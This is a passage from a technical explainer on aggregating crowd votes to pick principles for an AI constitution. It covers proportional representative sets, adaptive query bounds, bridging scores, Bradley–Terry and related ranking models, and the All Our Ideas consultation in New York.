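- Three people approve statement 1 and two of the couples, and each of them leaves out a different couple.
- Twelve people approve two statements from different couples, with one person for each such combination.

The first three people are a sixth of the population, so the set must include statement 1. Every statement has six approvals and every pair has two, so statement 1 cannot be identified from either count. It can be identified from triples, because two people approve statements 1, 2 and 3 together, while only one approves 1, 2 and 4. A fixed design then needs on the order of m³ queries, and in a vote of the 2023 size a triple has fewer than two joint answers.

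Halpern and colleagues used a computer search to raise this to m¹¹. They found a population with 73 statements that look identical in every combination of up to ten, although the representative set must include a particular one of them. They conclude that non-adaptive methods are impractical. But the m¹¹ result applies to sets of at least 72 statements, and a random choice of 72 of the 73 includes the required one with probability 72/73. The proof lowers this probability by adding separate blocs of voters, each with its own 73 such statements, but the set size k must be in the thousands before the chance of success falls to one half. The quadratic result is a more serious obstacle for a constitution of realistic length, because it makes failure likely even when k is 2.

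The number of queries needed is still unknown for most set sizes. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of exact, non-adaptive queries must grow in proportion to m to choose one statement, and in proportion to m² to choose two or three. They conjecture that the exponent keeps rising with the set size k.

### Choosing the next questions from earlier answers

An adaptive method avoids the search through all combinations, because it only needs to know how each statement would fit with the set it currently holds. The version by Halpern and colleagues adapts an earlier local-search algorithm for proportional approval voting:

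1. Start with any k statements.
2. Query the current set together with a batch of t − k outside statements, and repeat with new batches until every outside statement has had a turn.
3. Calculate how much each outside statement would add to the proportional score.
4. If no statement would add 1/k or more, stop.
5. Otherwise, add the statement with the largest gain, drop the member whose removal costs least, and return to step 2.

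The stopping rule works because whenever a group is under-represented, adding some statement would raise the average score by a large amount. Suppose ℓ × n/k people all approve the same ℓ statements, but each of them approves fewer than ℓ of the chosen ones. Then at least one of their shared statements is outside the set. Adding it would give each of them at least 1/ℓ of a point, so the average score would rise by at least ℓ/k × 1/ℓ = 1/k. There can therefore be no such group once no addition would raise the average by that much.

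The search also has to end. Suppose we add the best outside statement to the set, for a gain of g. A participant who approves r of the k + 1 statements would lose 1/r if any one of those r were removed, so the losses from removing each statement in turn add up to at most 1 per participant. Removing the new statement accounts for g of that total, which leaves at most 1 − g for the k original statements. We can therefore remove one of them for a loss of at most (1 − g)/k. When g is at least 1/k, the swap raises the score by at least 1/k². The score can never exceed 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, so the number of swaps is limited.

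A weaker guarantee is much cheaper. Let α be a number up to 1 and protect only groups that are 1/α times as large as before, so that α = 1/2 means twice as large. The search can then stop once no gain reaches 1/(αk). With H for the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, it needs at most this many exact queries:

- (m − k)/(t − k), rounded up × αk² / ((1 − α)k + 1) × H

The pool size m now enters only in proportion, where fixed queries needed its square or more.

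Real platforms have no exact queries, since each screen of questions gets one person's answers. Halpern and colleagues put every query to many randomly drawn people and estimate the gains from their answers. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, their proof needs at most:

- 578 × H × (m − k)/(t − k), rounded up × [αk² / ((1 − α)k + 1)]³ × log(4mk⁴/δ) people

The table applies both formulas to 275 statements, 34 answers per person and a 5% chance of failure.

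| Set size and guarantee | Exact queries | People, one query each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 statements, α = 1 | 3,500 | 390 billion |
| 10 statements, α = 1/2 | 290 | 230 million |
| 3 statements, α = 1 | 150 | 100 million |
| 3 statements, α = 1/2 | 30 | 800,000 |

The theorem describes how the required sample size scales, but it doesn't give a usable number for a real consultation. Its figures are upper limits for the least favourable population, with generous constants, and the algorithm may need far fewer people in practice. The algorithm is also wasteful because it throws away all earlier votes after each swap and shows hopeless statements to as many people as promising ones. Halpern and colleagues try to fix both problems in a second version, which reuses old votes to calculate upper and lower limits for each gain, shows promising statements more often, and swaps as soon as an improvement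 is sufficiently certain. Reusing votes needs care because earlier answers determined which statements people saw.

The guarantees assume that everyone answers every statement shown to them, that participants are independent random draws from the population the set is meant to represent, and that the pool is complete before the search begins. They don't cover statements that arrive too late for enough people to judge, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a submission deadline. Polis participants who leave when they please violate the first assumption, and the people who happen to visit on a given evening are unlikely to be random draws.

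The proofs also require t > k, so each person must answer more statements than the set will contain. They therefore don't cover a constitution of 75 principles when people answer 34 or 38 statements. If each person cast 28 votes, the median in Gelauff's Polis data, the proofs would cover sets of at most 27.

### Covering as many people as possible

Lindeboom and colleagues study diverse sets, which aim for coverage instead of proportionality. Coverage is a simpler aim, since in the 51/49 example nine A statements and one B statement already give everyone something they approve.

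The argument for adaptive questions also applies to coverage. In the example with one crucial statement (statement 1) and 39 lookalikes, any pair that includes statement 1 covers the whole population, while any two lookalikes cover only half. A fixed design that cannot find statement 1 will therefore usually get only half the best possible coverage.

A greedy method does better. It first picks the most approved statement, then repeatedly adds the one approved by the most people not yet covered. At any round, adding all k statements from the best possible set would close the gap between current and best coverage, so at least one of them closes at least 1/k of it, and the greedy pick closes at least as much. After k rounds, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains. For ten statements that is 35%, so greedy selection reaches at least 65% of the best coverage.

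Greedy selection also satisfies ordinary justified representation. As long as n/k uncovered people share a statement, each round covers at least that many, so after k such rounds nobody is left uncovered. Each round has to query only the statements chosen so far together with the remaining candidates. Choosing ten of 275 statements with 34 answers per query therefore takes 98 exact queries. The 3,500 queries in the table above are for the extended condition, and many organisers might reasonably settle for the ordinary one. Both figures must be multiplied by the number of people it takes to estimate one exact query.

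### Guarantees that hold however the gaps are filled

Organisers who already have a sparse matrix of votes cannot choose new questions, but they can check whether a proposed set would be representative whatever the missing votes are. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (Imber, Israel and colleagues, 2021) models voters who approve some options, disapprove others and leave the rest unknown. As with possible and necessary winners, a set possibly satisfies justified representation if it does so under at least one way of filling in the unknown votes, and necessarily satisfies it if it does so under every way.

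With thousands of gaps, there are far too many completions to check individually, but Imber and colleagues prove that checking one is enough to answer each question. For the "necessarily" question, it is the least favourable completion, in which everyone disapproves of the chosen statements they have not answered and approves of all the other statements they have not answered. A set that passes this test passes in every other completion, because removing an approval from a statement outside the set, or adding one to a chosen statement, can never create an unrepresented group.

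The test is too strict to be useful for small sets. Suppose each of the 1,002 participants answers a random 34 of the 275 statements, and the set is any ten statements. About 261 participants will have answered none of the ten, so the test counts them all as unrepresented. For any statement outside the set, about 228 of those 261 will not have answered it, and the test counts them as approving it. A group of 101 is enough for a violation, so the set fails even if everyone who answered the outside statement disagreed with it.

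However, a long list of popular principles could pass. If the organisers choose 75 of the 275 statements, the average participant has voted on about nine of the chosen ones. Only participants with no recorded approval of any chosen statement can contribute to a violation, and it takes 14 of them. There may not be that many if most participants like most of the principles. The 2023 voting quota would have helped the list pass. An open platform where a tenth of the participants leave after at most one vote would easily have 14 such people.

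Like the search for a necessary winner, the test works regardless of why votes are missing, but whoever runs it must decide whether a pass counts as disapproval or as unknown. Similar questions about voting rules can be computationally harder to answer. Imber and colleagues show that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given pair of statements could have the best coverage under some completion. They leave the corresponding question open for proportional approval voting. Deciding whether a set wins under every completion is easier, as long as the set is small.

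### Bridging scores that use every division

A representative set can satisfy everyone by including statements that each please a different group. Bridging scores are instead meant to identify single statements that people approve despite disagreeing about other things. Polis's group-aware consensus is a bridging score, but it depends on a single division of people into groups, which is sometimes unstable.

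Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, in *The Structure of Bridging*, replace that division with many. Every other statement y divides the participants into those who approve it and those who disapprove it. For each such division, their method takes the approval rates of statement x on the two sides, a₁ and a₂, and the share w of participants on the first side. A formula b turns these into a number, and the bridging score of x is the average over all the divisions:

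- bridging score of x = (1/m) × the sum over y of b(a₁, a₂; w)

They prove that a score has this form exactly when it satisfies three axioms. Additivity requires that when two pools of statements judged by the same people are merged, the score of x in the merged pool is the average of its scores in the two pools, weighted by pool size. Anonymity is defined as it is for voting rules. Homogeneity requires that the score stay the same if every participant is copied the same number of times.

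The proof applies additivity repeatedly to split the score into one part for each statement y. By anonymity, each part can depend only on four counts: how many people approve both x and y, only x, only y, or neither. By homogeneity, only the proportions of these counts matter, and they are equivalent to a₁, a₂ and w.

The result relies mainly on additivity, which is questionable when anyone can submit statements. If a pool contains ten versions of a statement about honesty, the division over honesty counts ten times in everyone's bridging score. Organisers would still have to merge duplicates or reduce their weight.

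The axioms don't determine the formula b, and the choice depends on what an even spread of support means. Blair and colleagues illustrate this with a statement approved by 60 people across two groups, one of 70 and one of 30. If 42 of the 70 and 18 of the 30 approve, the approval rate is 60% in both groups. If 30 approve in each group, the rates are 43% and 100%. Most people would probably call the first split more even, but Polis's product gives it the lower score.

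| Measure | 42 of 70 and 18 of 30 | 30 of 70 and 30 of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product of the rates (Polis) | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| p-mean with p = 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| p-mean with p = 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Lower of the two rates | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The product behaves this way because it counts pairs of approvers from opposite sides. There are 42 × 18 = 756 such pairs in the first case and 30 × 30 = 900 in the second. When the approval rates are equal, one more approver in the smaller group raises the product more than one more in the larger group. This may be desirable as a protection for minorities, but it means the score is not a measure of equal support.

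Pairwise disagreement also counts such pairs, but makes the result comparable across divisions of different sizes. Its formula is b = 4 × a₁w × a₂(1 − w). Averaged over all divisions, b is proportional to the total disagreement among the people who approve x, where the disagreement between two people is the share of statements on which their votes differ. Blair and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, this is the only formula that ranks statements as Polis does for any given division, ignores how the disapproving voters are distributed, and grows by a factor of c² when the two groups have equal approval rates and both rates are multiplied by c.

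The five complete ballots from the beginning illustrate which statements score highly. We count passes as disapproval and, for each statement, add up the number of statements on which each pair of its supporters disagree.

| Statement | Supporters | Disagreements among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B: say when unsure | all five | 16 |
| C: explain the reasons | Ines, Kofi, Lena, Mira | 8 |
| A: refuse medical advice | Ines, Jonas, Kofi | 2 |
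| D: take no side in politics | Lena, Mira | 0 |

A majority approved statement A, but its supporters agree on nearly everything else, so it scores close to zero. Lena and Mira voted identically except on E, which neither approved, so statement D does not bridge any disagreement.

The p-mean family starts from equal approval rates instead. Its general formula is (w × a₁ᵖ + (1 − w) × a₂ᵖ)^(1/p), with p at most 1. At p = 1 it equals the overall approval rate, however the voters are divided. As p falls, the side with the lower approval rate counts for more, and as p approaches −∞, only the lower rate matters. The commercial platform Remesh uses that lower rate, with groups fixed beforehand, such as Israelis and Palestinians. The value of p sets how much overall support to give up for a more even spread, and the axioms don't determine which p to use.

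### Why bridging needs so few participants

To estimate a bridging score from a sparse matrix, Blair and colleagues use only the people who voted on both x and y when they calculate the rates for that division. They prove that, to estimate pairwise disagreement for one statement within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have:

- n = 9,000 × ln(m/δ) / (ε²γ³) participants

Here γ is a lower limit on the share of participants who answer any given statement, the share who approve it and the share who disapprove it. The pool size m appears only inside a logarithm, whereas fixed queries for a representative set needed at least m². The two results are compatible because they hold different things constant.

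Halpern and colleagues fix the number of answers per person, while Blair and colleagues fix the share of the pool that each person answers. If the pool grows from 275 to 2,750 statements and people still answer 12% of it, the bound rises by only 27%, but each person must answer 340 statements instead of 34. If they still answer 34, the share falls to about 1.2% and the bound grows more than a thousandfold. Joint answers also become much rarer. With 34 answers each, ten times as many statements require a hundred times as many people to keep the same number of joint answers per pair of statements.

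Bridging scores are also easier to estimate because they involve only two statements at a time, but for the same reason they carry less information about sets. In the example where half the population approves only statement 1 and the other half approves 2 and 3, pairwise disagreement gives all three statements a score of zero, because the people who approve any given statement all have the same views. An organiser who knew every bridging score exactly would still have to guess which statement the set must include.

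Like the bound for representative sets, the logarithmic bound is too large to use as a sample size. With 275 statements, 34 answers each, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about four billion participants, and more if some statements have under 12% disapproval, as popular ones do. Blair and colleagues present it as a guide to how the required number of participants scales, and test their estimates on real votes separately. For most values of p, the p-mean bound also requires every statement to have some minimum support on both sides of every division.

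The main assumption is that each person's chance of answering a statement depends on the statement and not on the person. Polis data can violate this, because votes on unpopular statements come disproportionately from people who vote a lot. If those people see the issues differently from everyone else, the estimated scores converge on the wrong values, and adding participants does not correct them.

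For some problems, the number of statements and questions needed does not depend on the size of the pool. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues look for one statement that no group has strong grounds to veto. A group with 30% of the participants can veto a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% + ε of the pool to it, where ε is a tolerance. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they can find an acceptable statement with about 1/ε² randomly drawn statements and the same number of questions asking a participant for their least favourite in a list, even if the pool is infinite. They also prove that no method can always succeed with fewer. A sample is enough because a veto requires a large share of the pool, which a random draw is unlikely to miss. Sampling does not work as well for justified representation, because a large group may agree on only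 one statement among thousands, and the sample may not include it.

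## Statistical models that infer a common ranking from comparisons

A statistical model can rank the statements in a large pool even though most pairs get few direct comparisons or none. The model gives each statement a hidden strength, specifies how strengths produce votes, and finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Its ranking depends on the assumption that one set of strengths can describe all voters.

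### Fitting three statements by hand

The Bradley–Terry model gives each statement i a positive strength γᵢ. The probability that a participant prefers statement i to statement j is:

- P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so strengths of 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 8, 4 and 2. Many papers write γ as e^θ, which makes the probability depend on the difference between two θs.

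Suppose participants compare each pair of the statements P, Q and R 30 times.

| Pair | Recorded result | Fitted result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P against Q | 22–8 | 20–10 |
| Q against R | 22–8 | 20–10 |
| P against R | 22–8 | 24–6 |

The likelihood is the product of the model's probabilities for all 90 answers. It is highest when each statement's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which is 44 for P, 30 for Q and 16 for R. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition:

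- P: 30 × 4/6 + 30 × 4/5 = 20 + 24 = 44
- Q: 30 × 2/6 + 30 × 2/3 = 10 + 20 = 30
- R: 30 × 1/5 + 30 × 1/3 = 6 + 10 = 16

An iterative calculation finds these strengths. It starts with all three equal, and each round replaces each strength with the statement's wins divided by the sum, over its opponents, of (number of comparisons) / (γᵢ + γⱼ). The first round gives 2.75 : 1.88 : 1, the second gives 3.50 : 2.04 : 1, and later rounds approach 4 : 2 : 1.

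The model cannot reproduce three results of 22–8. Under the model, if P is stronger than Q and Q is stronger than R, then P must beat R by a wider margin than P beats Q or Q beats R. The mismatch could easily be chance with 30 comparisons per pair, but the same percentages with 300 per pair would be strong evidence against the model.

This rigidity also makes the model useful when answers are missing. If nobody had compared P with R and the other two pairs had split 20–10, the fit would again be 4 : 2 : 1, and the model would predict that P beats R 80% of the time.

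### Longer and partial rankings

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several statements. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the participant picks a favourite from all the statements, then a favourite from the rest, and so on. With the fitted strengths above:

- P(P, then Q, then R) = 4/(4 + 2 + 1) × 2/(2 + 1) = 8/21, or 38%

A partial ranking is compatible with several complete ones, and its likelihood is the sum of their probabilities. If a participant only reports preferring P to R, the compatible orders are P-Q-R, P-R-Q and Q-P-R. Their probabilities are 8/21, 4/21 and 8/35, which add up to 4/5, the Bradley–Terry probability for P and R alone. Q doesn't affect the result, so a statement the participant hasn't seen doesn't count as a loss. But if the participant chooses a top-two list from the whole pool, the omitted statements stay in the denominators,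 because the participant chose others over them.

*Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues) also lists the Mallows model among the most popular models. It has a central ranking instead of strengths, and a ranking's probability is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs it orders differently from the central ranking and φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 1/2, each additional disagreement halves the probability. With complete rankings, the most likely central ranking is the one Kemeny's rule picks. The Mallows model gives an order but no measure of how far apart two neighbouring statements are, which organisers might want to know when choosing a cut-off.

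### When votes do not determine the strengths

If a statement has won its only comparison, the Bradley–Terry fit gives it infinite strength, because raising its strength always makes that win more probable. The statement then ranks above even one that has won 95 of 100 comparisons. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe such cases as ones where the fitted probabilities reach 0 or 1.

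Lester Ford found the exact condition for a unique, finite estimate in 1957. However one divides the statements into two groups, some statement in each group must have beaten a statement in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) expresses this condition using a graph with an arrow from i to j whenever someone has preferred i to j. Every statement must be reachable from every other by following the arrows.

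Comparisons can link all the statements without meeting Ford's condition, as the newcomer with one win shows. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that the condition can only be checked once the results are in. Organisers can make it likely to hold by collecting more comparisons in advance, but a pool with some very strong or very weak statements needs more of them.

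Suppose participants compare P only with Q and R only with S, and P wins 20 of its 30 comparisons while R wins 27 of 30. P's estimated strength is twice Q's, and R's is nine times S's, but no comparison links the two pairs. Multiplying the strengths of both R and S by a million would leave the likelihood unchanged.

Regularisation, which adds a penalty for extreme strengths, always produces an answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add (λ/2) × the sum of the squared θs and prove that the penalised problem has exactly one solution. In the example, a very small λ gives these values:

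| | R | P | Q | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θ | 1.10 | 0.35 | −0.35 | −1.10 |

The votes determined the gap within each pair, but the penalty alone centred both pairs on zero. The fit would put R first even if everyone preferred both P and Q to R. Software will return a regularised ranking whether or not the votes support it, so an organiser should check the comparison graph before publishing one.

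### Agree and disagree votes as two tiers

A Plackett–Luce model can also take an agree/disagree ballot as a partial ranking with two tiers. If someone agrees with 24 statements and disagrees with four, their ballot orders 24 × 4 = 96 pairs and leaves the other 282 pairs among these statements unordered.

The exact likelihood looks forbidding, because it sums over every order in which the participant might have ranked the 24, and there are about 6 × 10²³ of them. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank*, call the general calculation for partial orders intractable. But they also describe the model in a way that gives a shortcut for two tiers. Each statement has a random clock that rings at an average rate of γᵢ, and the ranking is the order in which the clocks ring. The ballot then means that every agreed statement's clock rang before the first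 clock of a rejected statement. With G for the total strength of the rejected statements, the probability is a single integral, which a computer can evaluate easily:

- P(agreed above rejected) = ∫₀^∞ G e^(−Gt) × [the product of (1 − e^(−γᵢt)) over the agreed statements] dt

A common alternative is pair-breaking, which splits the ballot into its 96 pairs and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them as if each came from a separate question. This can bias the estimated strengths. Suppose the true strengths of P, Q and R are 4, 2 and 1, and each participant agrees with two of the three statements and rejects the one they rank last.

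| | P | Q | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True strength | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of being rejected | 10% | 29% | 61% |
| Strength fitted to the pairs | 5.8 | 2.1 | 1 |

A ballot orders P and Q only if one of them came last. On those ballots P beats Q 73% of the time, compared with 67% in a direct comparison. More ballots would not correct this, because the fitted strengths converge to the wrong values. The fitted order is still right here, but it can be wrong when statements appear on different kinds of ballot. If a fourth statement with a true strength of 5 appeared only in direct comparisons with R, its fitted strength would be 5, which would wrongly put it below P.

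Azari Soufiani and colleagues worked out which pairs are safe. They show that, for complete rankings, using all pairs gives consistent estimates, meaning ones that approach the true strengths as data accumulate. Using only neighbouring pairs does not, unless all the strengths are equal. Khetan and Oh (2016) explain the resulting rule for partial rankings in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*. A pair is safe only if its upper statement is a "separator", which means that the ballot places every other statement either above or below it. In a two-tier ballot, the upper statement is a separator only if it is the only one the voter agrees with, so if someone agrees with two or more, none of the pairs are safe.

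Even the exact likelihood discards information because it takes each participant's number of agreements as given, as Khetan and Oh do in their analysis. A participant who agrees with everything therefore contributes nothing, which is a real loss in a pool of widely popular principles. Latent-factor models avoid this by predicting each agreement directly.

### One ranking for two opposed groups

The five people from the first example disagree about A, the rule against medical advice. Among A, B and C, three of them rank A above B above C, and the other two rank B above C above A. In a large crowd with the same 60/40 split, A would beat both B and C with 60% of the votes, and B would beat C unanimously.

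If the platform shows each pair 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons, B 140 and C 40. The fitted strengths are 3.5, 4.7 and 1, so B comes first even though a majority prefers A to B. This is the Borda order, which the fit always reproduces when all pairs appear equally often. The fit makes each statement's expected wins equal its actual wins, and expected wins rise with strength, so a statement with more wins gets a higher strength. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for learning from human comparisons in general, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

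The match with ordinary Borda scores no longer holds when some pairs appear more often than others. In the next table, the platform shows A against C and B against C 100 times each, while the number of comparisons between A and B varies.

| Comparisons of A with B | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 1 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 400 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 1 |

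Opinions are the same in every row, but A overtakes B once their direct comparison appears more than twice as often as each of the others. A platform would produce the last row if it drew A and B four times as often as C. The survey by Halpern and colleagues gives the general result that, when a platform draws the two statements of a pair independently, the fit ranks statements by Borda scores that weight each opponent in proportion to how often it appears. Polis's lottery favours statements that early voters liked, so similar routing would make the ranking depend more on how statements do against popular rivals.

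If participants shared one set of strengths, the choice of pairs would affect the precision of the estimates but not what they converge to. Refitting the model with different weights on the pairs can therefore test the assumption of shared strengths. If the order changes by more than sampling error can explain, no single set of strengths fits the votes.

A more direct test compares the win rates the model predicts with the recorded ones. In the first row of the table, the model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time, but A wins 60%. This test needs many votes on each pair, or on groups of similar pairs. It can also miss a deep division among voters. If half the voters ranked A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair would split 50–50, and a model that gave all three equal strengths would fit perfectly.

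Models that infer a common ranking can fit poorly even on harmless subjects. Azari Soufiani and colleagues ran their estimators on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The estimators performed differently than on simulated data, and the researchers suspect that the Plackett–Luce model fits sushi preferences poorly.

### Unanimity and majority failures

Much of the recent theory comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of chatbot responses and a reward model, usually based on Bradley–Terry, learns from those choices to score responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the loss functions behind such models as implicit aggregation rules. The results apply equally when people compare principles.

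*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the two axioms that recur in this work. Pareto optimality, or unanimity, requires the result to rank one option above another if every voter does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. In the 60/40 crowd, that ranking is A, B, C. When all pairs are shown equally often and each statement has its own strength, Bradley–Terry satisfies Pareto optimality, as Borda does, but it fails pairwise majority consistency because it returns B, A, C.

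One common repair is to replace the votes on each pair with the majority result before fitting. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, this turns the result into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A would then rank first, but it would never lose, so Ford's condition would fail and the fit would need a penalty. The repair also requires several votes on every pair, which a large pool rarely has.

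Unanimity can also fail if the model calculates strengths from features of the statements, such as an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning). An organiser might do this to score a new statement before anyone has compared it with others. Suppose each statement has a caution score and a clarity score, and its strength is e^θ, where θ is a weighted sum of the two scores.

| Statement | Caution | Clarity |
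| --- | --- | --- |
| W | 0 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 4 | 1 |
| Y′ | 4 | 1.01 |

When two statements differ in caution, 60% of participants prefer the more cautious one and 40% prefer the less cautious one. When two statements are equally cautious, everyone prefers the clearer one, so everyone prefers Y′ to Y. If every pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives caution a weight of about 0.17 and clarity a weight of about −0.18, so Y ranks above Y′.

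The mistake arises because X has one more unit of caution than W and beats it 60 to 40, while Y has three more units than X and beats it by the same margin. A model with only two weights accounts for this weaker effect per unit by penalising Y's clarity. The unanimous votes for Y′ over Y hardly affect the fit, because the two statements have nearly identical features.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that this is a general weakness of linear models. With Bradley–Terry and a broad class of other loss functions, the best linear fit violates both axioms for some populations, even when all pairs are compared equally often. The theorem does not establish how often such failures occur.

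There are partial remedies. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that Ge and colleagues regained the guarantees by adapting a voting rule to the linear setting. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that produced fewer violations of both axioms than linear Bradley–Terry and accepts partial preferences and majority cycles. If every statement in the pool already has a reasonable number of comparisons, giving each statement its own strength seems safer because it avoids the problem.

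All these methods are limited by the fact that a comparison doesn't show how much someone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to a few users, but the comparisons show only that most people chose answers without it. The researchers prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

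### Mixtures and the data they need

A mixture model drops the assumption of one common ranking. It supposes that participants belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own strengths. With π_g for the share of participants in group g, the probability of a ballot is:

- P(ballot) = the sum over groups of π_g × P(ballot | strengths of group g)

Fitting a single Plackett–Luce model to votes on 200 statements requires estimating 199 ratios between the statements' strengths. A mixture of two such models requires estimating 398 ratios and one group's share of the voters from the same votes.

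The number of answers each participant gives also matters. In the earlier crowd, where half the people rank A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, one comparison per person produces answers that look exactly like those of a crowd that chooses at random. Asking each person to compare both A with B and B with C reveals the difference. Everyone in the divided crowd who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, so these two answers occur together in half of all cases, compared with a quarter in the random crowd. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports more generally that, for models with features, one comparison per person cannot distinguish broad indifference from strong opposition, while two can identify the mix of opinions under mild conditions.

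Too few statements can also make a mixture impossible to identify. Zhao, Piech and Xia prove that if there are k groups and at most 2k − 1 options, different mixtures can produce the same distribution of rankings. Even unlimited complete rankings of three statements therefore cannot always identify two groups, though four statements are enough. Large pools easily meet this condition, so the harder task is to assign people to groups. Suppose one group prefers A to B 80% of the time and the other 20%. One vote for A multiplies the odds that a person belongs to the first group by four, and three similar votes multiply them by 64. Participants who leave after one vote will remain hard to place, as will those who saw only statements on which the groups agree.

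Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a less demanding check, in which the model estimates a spread of strengths for each option instead of a single value. They tried it on chatbot responses that raters had compared for either helpfulness or harmlessness. In one version of the method, differences between the options accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in strength when the two sets of comparisons were kept separate, but only 53% when they were mixed. In another version, the shares were 63% and 53% for the separate sets and 41% for the mixed set. The shares evidently depend on the method, but the drop in both versions suggests that the check can detect when one scale combines different standards.

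None of these methods specifies how to weigh the groups it finds. An organiser who fits a mixture model gets several rankings and still needs a rule to combine them, such as a bridging score or a representative set.

### All Our Ideas in New York

The website All Our Ideas applied a model of this kind in a real consultation. In October 2010, the New York City Mayor's Office used it to ask which of two ideas was better for creating a "greener, greater" city. The office started with 25 ideas of its own. Over about four months, participants submitted 464 more, and the office accepted 244 of them. Salganik and Levy count 1,436 respondents and 31,893 responses, including 3,178 clicks on "I can't decide".

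The site draws pairs at random but favours those with few votes. A pair's weight is 1/(n + 1), where n is its number of votes so far, with a cap so that no pair appears too often. A pair that nobody has judged is up to ten times as likely to appear as one with nine votes, which helps late submissions catch up. Unlike the weights in Polis's lottery, these weights do not depend on which idea people preferred, so they move the data towards the even coverage under which Bradley–Terry fits match Borda scores. Coverage was still thin. Salganik and Levy analysed 26,604 valid votes on 269 ideas, an average of 198 appearances per idea but only 0.74 votes per pair.

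During the vote, the site displays a simple score that it can update immediately, the percentage of comparisons an idea has won, smoothed in the same way as Polis's agreement rates. A new idea starts at 50 and rises to 67 if it wins its first comparison, which puts it ahead of an idea that has won 66 of 100. The score does not account for the strength of an idea's opponents, and a person who answers 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who answers once.

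For the final analysis, Salganik and Levy fitted a hierarchical model, which estimates individual opinions and the average opinion together. Each respondent j has a separate value θ for each idea:

- P(j prefers a to b) = Φ(θ_ja − θ_jb), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution
- θ_jk comes from a normal distribution with mean μ_k and standard deviation 1
- μ_k comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2

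The first line is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces Bradley–Terry's formula with a normal curve and gives nearly the same results. The second allows opinions of an idea to vary between people while pooling information about its average appeal, and the third keeps estimates finite when an idea has few votes. An idea's final score is 100 times the estimated chance that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer it to a randomly chosen rival. This is explicitly a Borda-style average, but it counts every respondent and every rival equally, however often they appeared in the data.

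The priors in the last two lines leave a new idea's score very uncertain. Suppose a new idea has won its only comparison, against an opponent whose average appeal is known to be zero. Under these assumptions, the estimated chance that another respondent would prefer it to that opponent is about 69%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 99%. The point estimate is close to the simple score of 67, but the wide interval shows that one vote gives little information. For the New York data, the two kinds of score had a correlation of about 0.95, but the full model took about 36 hours to compute.

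The opinion matrix has 1,397 rows and 269 columns, almost 376,000 values. For about 90% of these values, the respondent had not voted on the idea, so the model drew the value from other respondents' opinions of it. In an example Salganik and Levy invented to show how this can go wrong, vegans love bicycles, everyone else hates them, and vegans answer more questions. The model then fills in the missing opinions on bike racks mostly from vegans' votes and overstates support. Salganik and Levy suggest adding respondents' characteristics to the model. They expect the most trouble from the assumption that opinions on each idea follow a normal curve, which would fail if respondents split into two opposed camps. Doubling or halving the curve's standard deviation of 1 made essentially no difference to the results, but that test still assumed a normal curve.

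Participants had submitted eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas, including the winner, a ban on fracking in the city's watershed, which shows that an open pool can turn up popular proposals that the organisers did not list. But participants submitted 244 of the 269 ideas, and a random top ten would contain about nine of theirs, so the result isn't evidence that their ideas were better on average. Salganik and Levy found that the office's own ideas had the higher average score, and they attribute the participants' success to the number and variety of their submissions.

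Comparisons are relative, so an idea with a score of 50 may have everyone's support in a strong pool or nobody's in a weak one. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) argues that pairwise comparisons may not be useful where options can carry equal weight and choosing one does not exclude another. This applies to a constitution for an AI system, which can include both honesty and political neutrality. Organisers who use comparisons to find the strongest candidates would still need to hold an agree/disagree vote on those candidates to learn which ones people accept.

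## How many votes a reliable collective order needs

The approval rates from an agree/disagree vote are estimates, and their accuracy depends largely on how many people answered each statement. Ranking the statements takes more votes than estimating the rates, because neighbouring statements often have almost the same support.

### Getting every approval rate within a margin

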